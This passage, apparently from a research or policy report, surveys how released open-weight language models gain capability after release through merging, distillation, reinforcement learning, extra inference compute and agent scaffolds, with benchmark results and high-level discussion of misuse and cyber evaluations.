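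merged weights = W₀ + λ × [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + …],

where W₀ is the original, W₁ and W₂ are fine-tunes, and λ sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.54 in a fine-tune for mathematics and 0.48 in one for programming. The changes are +0.04 and −0.02, so with λ = ½ the merged weight is 0.51. The hope is that the merged model will be good at both subjects, and the whole operation takes little more than arithmetic on downloaded files.

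Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging works on the varied fine-tunes that people actually share. They merged random selections of their 12 fine-tuned versions of each model, using six methods. With task arithmetic, a merge of two versions beat the original only about half the time, and the average gain was zero. Merges of six or more beat it every time, but the average gain was only 1.0 point even with all 12. Two other methods, TIES and Model Stock, gained about 0.1 points. Iso-C, a more elaborate method, lost 5.4 points, apparently because it moved the weights too far from the original.

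Oddly, 12 fine-tunes that mostly make a model worse make it better when combined. A likely reason is that the useful changes are partly similar and add up, while the damage differs between fine-tunes and tends to cancel out. The benefit is modest, though, and merging can fail badly. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "merging collapse", in which some combinations of specialist models lose most of their ability regardless of the merging method. It also cites evidence that reported gains shrink when a task requires the merged model to use several skills together. A dangerous project would often require combining skills in this way. On present evidence, merging adds much less to effective capability than a good fine-tune does.

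### Why weakly tuned models gain most

Mistral-7B started with by far the lowest scores in the 2,000-model study and gained the most. One reason is that it had more room to improve, but that cannot be the only reason, because its best version also eliminated a larger share of the official model's errors. In mathematics, the share was 68%, compared with 23% for the best Qwen-7B version. On the combined score, the figures are 32% and 4%.

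The quality of the developer's own fine-tuning probably explains much of the rest, as METR's experiment on GPT-4 suggested. Hochlehnert and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing models at several stages of tuning. Reinforcement learning by outsiders raised the raw Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on a set of 500 competition problems, but Qwen's official assistant, built from the same raw model, scored 82.9%. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-7B, which had already learned from long written reasoning, went from 94.1% to 93.5% after outsiders applied reinforcement learning.

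A model's age also matters. Mistral-7B came out in 2023, about a year before the other three, so its fine-tuners could use newer datasets and stronger teacher models than its developer had. The study cannot separate the effect of these later resources from that of poor initial tuning. OpenThinker shows that later resources can help even a competently tuned model. Qwen had tuned its assistant well by the standards of 2024, but the model's AIME score still more than doubled once people could train it on R1's reasoning.

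## Reasoning training and distillation on released weights

OpenThinker's gain came from distillation. Distillation and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards have produced the largest general gains on released models. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new ability or mostly elicits ability the model already had. They therefore also disagree about how much of a later gain a developer could find before release.

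### How the two methods work

In distillation, the student predicts each token of the teacher's written solutions in turn, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more probable. A student that never checks an answer by substituting it back into the equation can learn to do so from examples in the teacher's solutions.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need written solutions, only problems whose answers a program can check. In the method DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same question. In the simplest version, the program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each answer i:

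A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +3.87 and that of each wrong answer −0.26, so a correct answer has a stronger effect when it is rare. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This method therefore helps only if the model sometimes succeeds on its own, whereas a student model can learn from a teacher's solution to a problem the student has never solved.

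### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek released V3, with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. R1 followed in January 2025, built from the same raw model, V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the use of a required format. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in all. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

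This version, R1-Zero, produced output that was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from V3-Base in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on selected outputs, and a second round of reinforcement learning. The table compares R1 with V3, the assistant DeepSeek had already made from the same base. Current models do far better than either.

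| Test | V3 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The largest gains came in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run, and R1 improved less there. Leaked test questions cannot explain most of the gain in mathematics, because R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which came out after its training, while V3 solved about 22%.

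DeepSeek did this work itself, with resources that few outsiders have. But anyone who tested V3 in December 2024 would have measured 39% on AIME, and a few weeks later a model trained from the same base scored 80%.

DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples generated with R1 to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models, without any reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the distilled Qwen models scored from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% at 32 billion. The two Llama models scored 50.4% at 8 billion and 70.0% at 70 billion. Guo and colleagues don't give the models' scores before fine-tuning, but they measured OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at 9.3%.

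DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation on Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after distillation from R1. Distillation also did better on science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming (57.2% against 40.2%), and it needed far less computing power. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models early in the project, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

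### Smaller datasets and newer models

Distillation can work with far fewer examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired them with written reasoning from Google's Gemini, and fine-tuned Qwen's 32-billion-parameter assistant on them. The resulting model scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when software made it reason for longer. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored higher after training on 800 times as many examples, but it also had a different teacher and starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

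Researchers have since reported large gains on newer open models. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning on pairs of problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These results show that a better arrangement of training problems can improve a model beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves.

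### Evidence for elicitation

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, argues that it mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model. Lambert compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then makes the car much faster by working on everything else. Between two versions of the open model OLMoE Instruct, Lambert's team raised the average score on its post-training tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the initial training untouched. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can achieve more than fine-tuning on millions of worked examples, which would be odd if the model were learning the subject from scratch. Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when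 a skill is entirely new.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

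With that many attempts, a model can sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The untrained model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and to 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. In programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests, the untrained models also caught up with the trained ones. The untrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

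These results are strong evidence that the training runs in the study mainly made models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. The study cannot show that reinforcement learning always has this limit, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model solve problems that the original could not.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that account for the gain from reinforcement learning, which had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They had the base model generate answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the combination scored 18.4%, recovering about nine tenths of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening,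 recovered about a third.

The untrained model could therefore do most of the writing, given help at a small number of points. But accuracy fell to 4.5% when the researchers instead forced the model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions, to imitate the trained model's habit of stopping to reconsider. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the trained model when to reconsider, as well as many less noticeable choices of wording.

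### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when trained with random rewards, and 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so whatever produced the extra correct answers must already have been in the model.

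The gain may not have come from better reasoning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training brings out memorised answers. The training may instead amplify Qwen's existing tendency to reason in a style resembling code. Part of the gain could also come from a low starting score, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, partly because other researchers have seen gains on models outside the Qwen family.

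The random-reward result is a reason to distrust this family of models' gains on older benchmarks. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have used these models heavily. R1's gain held up on new problems, so the result doesn't undermine it.

### Evidence for new ability

Most of the training runs in these comparisons were short. Nvidia tried a much longer one in its ProRL work. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. ProRL's developers have argued that base models catch up only in subjects where they already had plenty of training, and that reinforcement learning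 can add a lot elsewhere.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of ProRL's developers, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model solved 96% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved 100%, so even this gain was elicitation by the standard of repeated sampling. Across all the tests, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model solved.

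Some of those 223 differences must be due to luck, because a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts will succeed in some tests and fail in others. Luck is less likely to explain why ProRL's first version stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the developers' argument.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) collects math problems that small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. If a model trained from one of them solves any of these problems, that counts as an expansion of what it can solve. The ProRL model did poorly on these problems, and so did DeepScaleR, the only fine-tune that clearly improved on its base in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests.

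However, a decline in success over many attempts can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) points out that a model which solves a problem once in 8 attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably improve the model's pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails to solve other problems. In the paper's experiment, a Qwen model's single-attempt score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

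They also found that ordinary training made the model able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Under the GRPO formula, a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. Their setup gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so training can presumably steer the model away from failed approaches before it has found a successful one.

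### Combining skills

The dispute is partly about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it completes the task 12% of the time. Before training, the model could already do each step some of the time, but a tester who gave it 1,000 attempts at the whole task would almost certainly have seen only failures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving solvable sub-tasks until the model can chain them together.

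*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested such combinations on three small models, following a design by Yuan and colleagues. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu taught the models each operation separately, then asked them to apply sequences of two to four operations that included both. All three models performed the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test sequences in 64 attempts each.

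Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised the success rate of Google's Gemma-3-1B from zero to 47.6%. According to the training logs, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training sequences at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which was apparently enough for training to build on. The Qwen models also improved once Qu had shown them some worked sequences. After 100 of these examples, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 6.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%.

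These are toy problems tested on very small models, and real tasks don't break down so neatly. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often failed to help models combine them. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Still, Qu's results help explain why the evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. It can greatly improve a skill that a model shows very rarely, but it usually fails if the model never succeeds during training. A few worked examples from a person or a stronger model can supply the first successes.

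### What sampling before release could reveal

If later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, a developer can look for the gains in advance by giving the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task and treating even one success as a warning. There is some evidence for this. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that success over many attempts is a good indicator of how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar relationship for models at earlier stages of training.

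Sampling a base model many times tends to overestimate what reinforcement learning will achieve. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each, the trained model's single-attempt score was still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a test that produces too many warnings doesn't help a developer decide what to release.

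It is also hard to predict which tasks will improve. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, examined 18 training runs on two small base models, focusing on mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved. Runs by different groups largely improved on the same problems, so the gains were predictable in principle. But the signals available before training, including the success rates of the base model and a larger model, captured only 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other. The gains of a single existing fine-tune were a better predictor. This suggests that a developer would learn more about likely gains by fine-tuning a copy of its model than by sampling the original.

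Failure on every attempt is only moderately reassuring. After zero successes in 1,024 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A training run like R1-Zero's makes millions of attempts across many related problems, and can find and reinforce successes that the tester missed. In Qu's test, Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts before training and succeeded almost half the time afterward. Large samples also take a lot of compute. The experiments and analyses for *MATH-Beyond* took over 20,000 GPU-hours, although the models had at most 8 billion parameters and a program could check every answer. For many dangerous tasks, an expert would have to judge each attempt.

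The gain from distillation is harder to predict because it depends on the teacher as well as the base model. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts they allowed. Wu and colleagues trained one Qwen model in two ways on the same dataset. Fine-tuning on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four.

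Some of the advantage of distilled models may come from their longer answers, which use more computation per attempt. A set of 1,000 examples also seems too small to teach a model much new mathematics, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as a sign that reasoning ability was latent in the original weights. Even if it was, Yue and colleagues' comparison suggests that repeated sampling of the base model would have missed part of that ability.

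Before releasing a model, a developer can train it on the outputs of the best teacher available and measure the result, but that result goes out of date when a better teacher appears. For example, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the developers of the s1 models replaced Gemini's written reasoning with R1's after R1 came out, then fine-tuned Qwen models of several sizes on it. Alibaba had released those Qwen models in 2024, when no test could have included R1's solutions.

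## Spending more computation on each answer

Anyone who runs a model can also get better results from it without changing its weights by using more computation on each task, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or search. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a longer answer uses more computation. It also lets the model build on the steps it has already written. When the text grows too long for the model to read at once, software can replace the older part with a summary.

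In search, a checker scores unfinished solutions and the model continues only from the promising ones. Search greatly improved DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the program's final network a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 when it explored possible continuations first. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

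### How success grows with repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.05, fifty attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

A benchmark score of 5% is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty, so it does not support the same prediction. The table compares three invented benchmarks on which a model averages 5% with one attempt per task.

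| Success rates on the individual tasks | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 10% | 5% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 5% | 50% | 50% |

More attempts would not have helped the chat-window model in the billing example, because it never received the file with the faulty function.

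Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early measurements in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which used two closed models, solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o (29.6% against 24.0%), at less than a third of the cost. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, but the older Pythia models solved none.

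Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the shape of these curves. On any single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over many problems often improves more slowly, following a power law:

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. This happens when a benchmark contains enough problems with success rates close to zero, since these are the ones left unsolved after many attempts. In the evenly spread example above, b is 1, so ten times as many attempts reduces the unsolved share from about 20% to 2%.

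Schaeffer and colleagues use this to forecast results for large numbers of attempts. They estimate the distribution of success rates from a moderate number of attempts, then calculate the rest of the curve. On synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extending the measured curve directly. But the forecast relies on an assumed distribution for problems the model hasn't yet solved, some of which it may be unable to solve.

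### Recognising the right answer

Generating many attempts at a problem helps only if there is a way to identify a correct one. Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage", and the ability to identify correct attempts "precision". On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best of three methods for choosing a final answer increased the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

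One of those methods was majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 5 of 100 attempts. Majority voting picks the right answer if the 95 wrong answers are all different, but it picks a wrong one if 30 of them are the same. In that second case, more attempts make the wrong result more certain.

The other two methods used a learned verifier, a second model trained to score answers. One kept the highest-scoring answer and the other weighted the votes by score, and both stopped improving at around 100 attempts. A better verifier might improve results further. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning for a verifier to detect in over 90%, even on problems that the model rarely solved. If someone publishes a better verifier after a model's release, users can pick out correct answers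 that the model was already producing.

Automatic tests make it much easier to recognize a correct answer in programming, but faulty programs sometimes pass them. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program in 20% of attempts and a faulty program that still passes the tests in 5%. If it is rerun until a program passes, that program will be correct 20/25, or 80%, of the time, and allowing more attempts won't raise that figure. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt is still more reliable.

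Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on them. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computation. When the researchers penalized each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, because passing programs were most likely to be faulty on tasks that needed many attempts.

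DeepSeek-Coder's 56% may be too high for the same reason, since Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose repairs and to score them. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid the problem because they accept only valid proofs. Repeated attempts therefore help most when checking an answer is accurate and takes little computation.

### Tests with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much newer models gain from extra computation. The team, based mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six closed models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could work far beyond the usual limits and submit new answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they were told whether each answer was correct.

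The table gives the average gain from the larger budgets. Its last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that use the same number of tokens in total.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain, in points | One long run | Any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
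| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The two software tests gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench scores stopped rising within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it is based on only 12 problems.

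In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, which is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer. This is hardest on the two tests with the largest differences, which cover expert knowledge and medical advice. Within a single run on the expert questions, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points without it.

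In cybersecurity, a program can often check whether an attack worked. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Older models usually stopped improving early, but those released from November 2025 onward made better use of the extra tokens.

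Tests with small token budgets particularly underestimate performance on long tasks, since agents need more tokens for work that takes people longer. AISI estimated time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR had used 50%. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours of human work with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also appeared about 60% faster with the larger budget.

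### Budgets after release

A company that hosts a model can limit the tokens it spends on each request and can notice when a customer submits the same task thousands of times. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once the weights are public. A release test run at one computation budget therefore measures the model's performance only at that budget, and users can exceed it whenever they are willing to pay for more computation.

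As token prices fall, users can get better results for the same money by using more tokens on each task. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. If token prices halved every year, a user who spent the same amount on each task would gain about 5.4 points a year from the same weights, until additional tokens began to help less.

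This also weakens rules based on training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Ord suggests that using ten times more computation per answer improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would then perform like one trained with about 10^26.8. This estimate is very rough because the benefit varies so much between tasks. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the emerging view among researchers is that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but are not enough on their own to regulate AI.

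### Whether running costs limit misuse

Ord also argued in early 2025 that this trend could make open-weight models less dangerous. The developer pays for training, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the resulting abilities for free. But when abilities depend on heavy computation for each answer, users have to pay for that computation every time. Ord expected open-weight models that rely on it to be less useful to their users and to spread dangerous capabilities less.

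Ord's appendix includes a formula that shows when this holds. Leaving out constants, the cost of running a model is

running cost ≈ d × N × I,

where d is the number of answers, N the number of parameters and I the number of tokens per answer. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent, and 10,000 times more computation raises that to $100. A million answers then cost $100 million, which would deter almost anyone, but ten answers cost only $1,000. High running costs are therefore a much better protection against misuse on a large scale than against a person who needs a few very good answers.

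Ord accepts this point in the revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published in October 2025. Ord expects the risks of open weights to fall only "somewhat", and adds that misuse requiring just a few tasks could become more likely because more models would reach the necessary level.

Prices measured since then also suggest that cost does little to prevent single attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. It estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is far cheaper.

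### Stalled runs and costly failures

Cheap runs help little if the model stops making progress. In the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a strong closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. McFadyen and colleagues saw stalls in other fields too. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Their software stopped a run after three such answers in a row, so some of these runs might otherwise have recovered.

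A better model can get past a stall. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of at least one success in 22 runs would be about 90%. However, one success in ten runs is weak evidence for that rate, since it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

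Extra computation may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents with larger computation budgets solved more of Cybench, a set of offensive security puzzles, but did not do meaningfully better on a test of defensive work. Because the comparison includes only one defensive test, it is weak evidence of a general difference.

The simulated network has no active defenders and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed run costs only tokens. On a real network, a failure can end the whole attempt. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to detection with probability q. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

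p / (p + q − pq).

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, the attacker has about a 21% chance of succeeding before being detected, whereas without detection the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Failures are a setback in laboratory work too, because each one uses up materials and time. Detection offers less protection when an attacker can practise on a private copy of the target's software, where nobody else sees the failures.

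## Agent scaffolds and training for software engineering

Researchers have measured the effect of scaffolds, like the one in the billing example, more thoroughly in software engineering than in most fields. They have also repeatedly retrained the same open weights, which makes it possible to follow one released model for a year and a half.

### An agent's loop on one bug

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) compares two agents' attempts to fix a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays of data. A user reported that the function `swap_dims`, which should return a changed copy of a dataset, was also changing the original.

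An agent is a model running in a loop. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and a set of tools, usually a command line, a file editor and a way to submit the finished work. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and one tool call. The scaffold carries out the call and adds the output to the text the model reads next. On a typical bug, the model searches for the function named in the report, reads the code, edits it, runs some tests, reads the error messages and edits again. The loop ends when the model submits its changes or reaches a step limit.

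One of the two agents ran in OpenHands, a popular open-source scaffold, and searched for code by matching text. A text search finds the line where a name appears but not where the function ends, so the agent needed four steps to piece the function together. At step 40 it was still gathering information. It ran tests from step 54 to step 81 without locating the fault, and failed after 91 steps.

The other agent had navigation tools like those in a code editor, which can jump from a function's use to its definition. At step 22, it made such a jump and found a helper function that returned the original object instead of a copy. It fixed the bug in 57 steps. Song and colleagues chose this example to showcase the tools, and the average benefit was much smaller.

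### What each part of a scaffold repairs

Tools let the model see and check things it otherwise could not. The scaffold also has to supply memory, because a language model keeps nothing between calls, so it gives the model the history of the task at each step. One of Song and colleagues' models read an average of 5.5 million tokens per task and wrote only 32,500. Some scaffolds shorten or summarise the older steps.

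Weak models also get stuck. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, running in OpenHands, repeated the same action three times in a row on 29.4% of tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version finished 45.8% of tasks without changing any code. A more restrictive scaffold can take the model through fixed stages, such as finding the right file and then editing it, which gives it fewer chances to get off track.

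Other models write a correct fix but fail to submit it. During reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues' agent sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests until it ran out of steps. In about 24% of the runs that ended this way, the code already contained a correct fix. A scaffold can recover these fixes by submitting the current code when the steps run out, and it can tell the model at every step how many remain. It can also repeat the whole loop several times and use a verifier to choose among the results.

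### SWE-bench Verified

Most of the results in this field come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from that time. After the agent finishes, graders run tests that it never saw. Some of these tests failed before the fix and should now pass, and others check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Most of the tasks are small. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers' own fixes changed an average of 14 lines.

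People selected the 500 tasks from a larger set for clear descriptions and reliable tests, but errors remain. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later audits. OpenAI looked at tasks that models often fail and found that most had tests that could reject a correct fix. Another group wrote stronger tests, which rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests. SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, has similar problems, and an estimated 30% of its tasks are broken.

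Contamination is also likely, since the fixes were public on GitHub long before the benchmark existed. An agent can also find the fix during the test if its copy of the project includes later commits. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) deleted those commits before running their agents. For many of the earlier scores they list, it is unclear whether the agents could look up the fix.

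By early 2026 the benchmark was also close to saturation. Ludwig and colleagues measured the open-weight MiniMax-M2.5 at 80.2%. Because so many of the remaining tasks have doubtful tests, small differences at that level mean little. OpenAI said in the title of a February 2026 statement, cited in *DeNovoSWE* (2026), that the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding capabilities.

These problems matter less for an old model whose initial score was very low. Contamination in Qwen2.5-Coder's original training cannot by itself explain why its score rose afterwards. Later training may, however, have made the model better at using fixes it had already memorised.

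### Practice tasks and teachers

In 2024, anyone who wanted to train an open model as a coding agent lacked practice tasks. Each task needs a bug, a working installation of the software and tests that check whether the bug is fixed. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of work setting up SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks from 11 projects.

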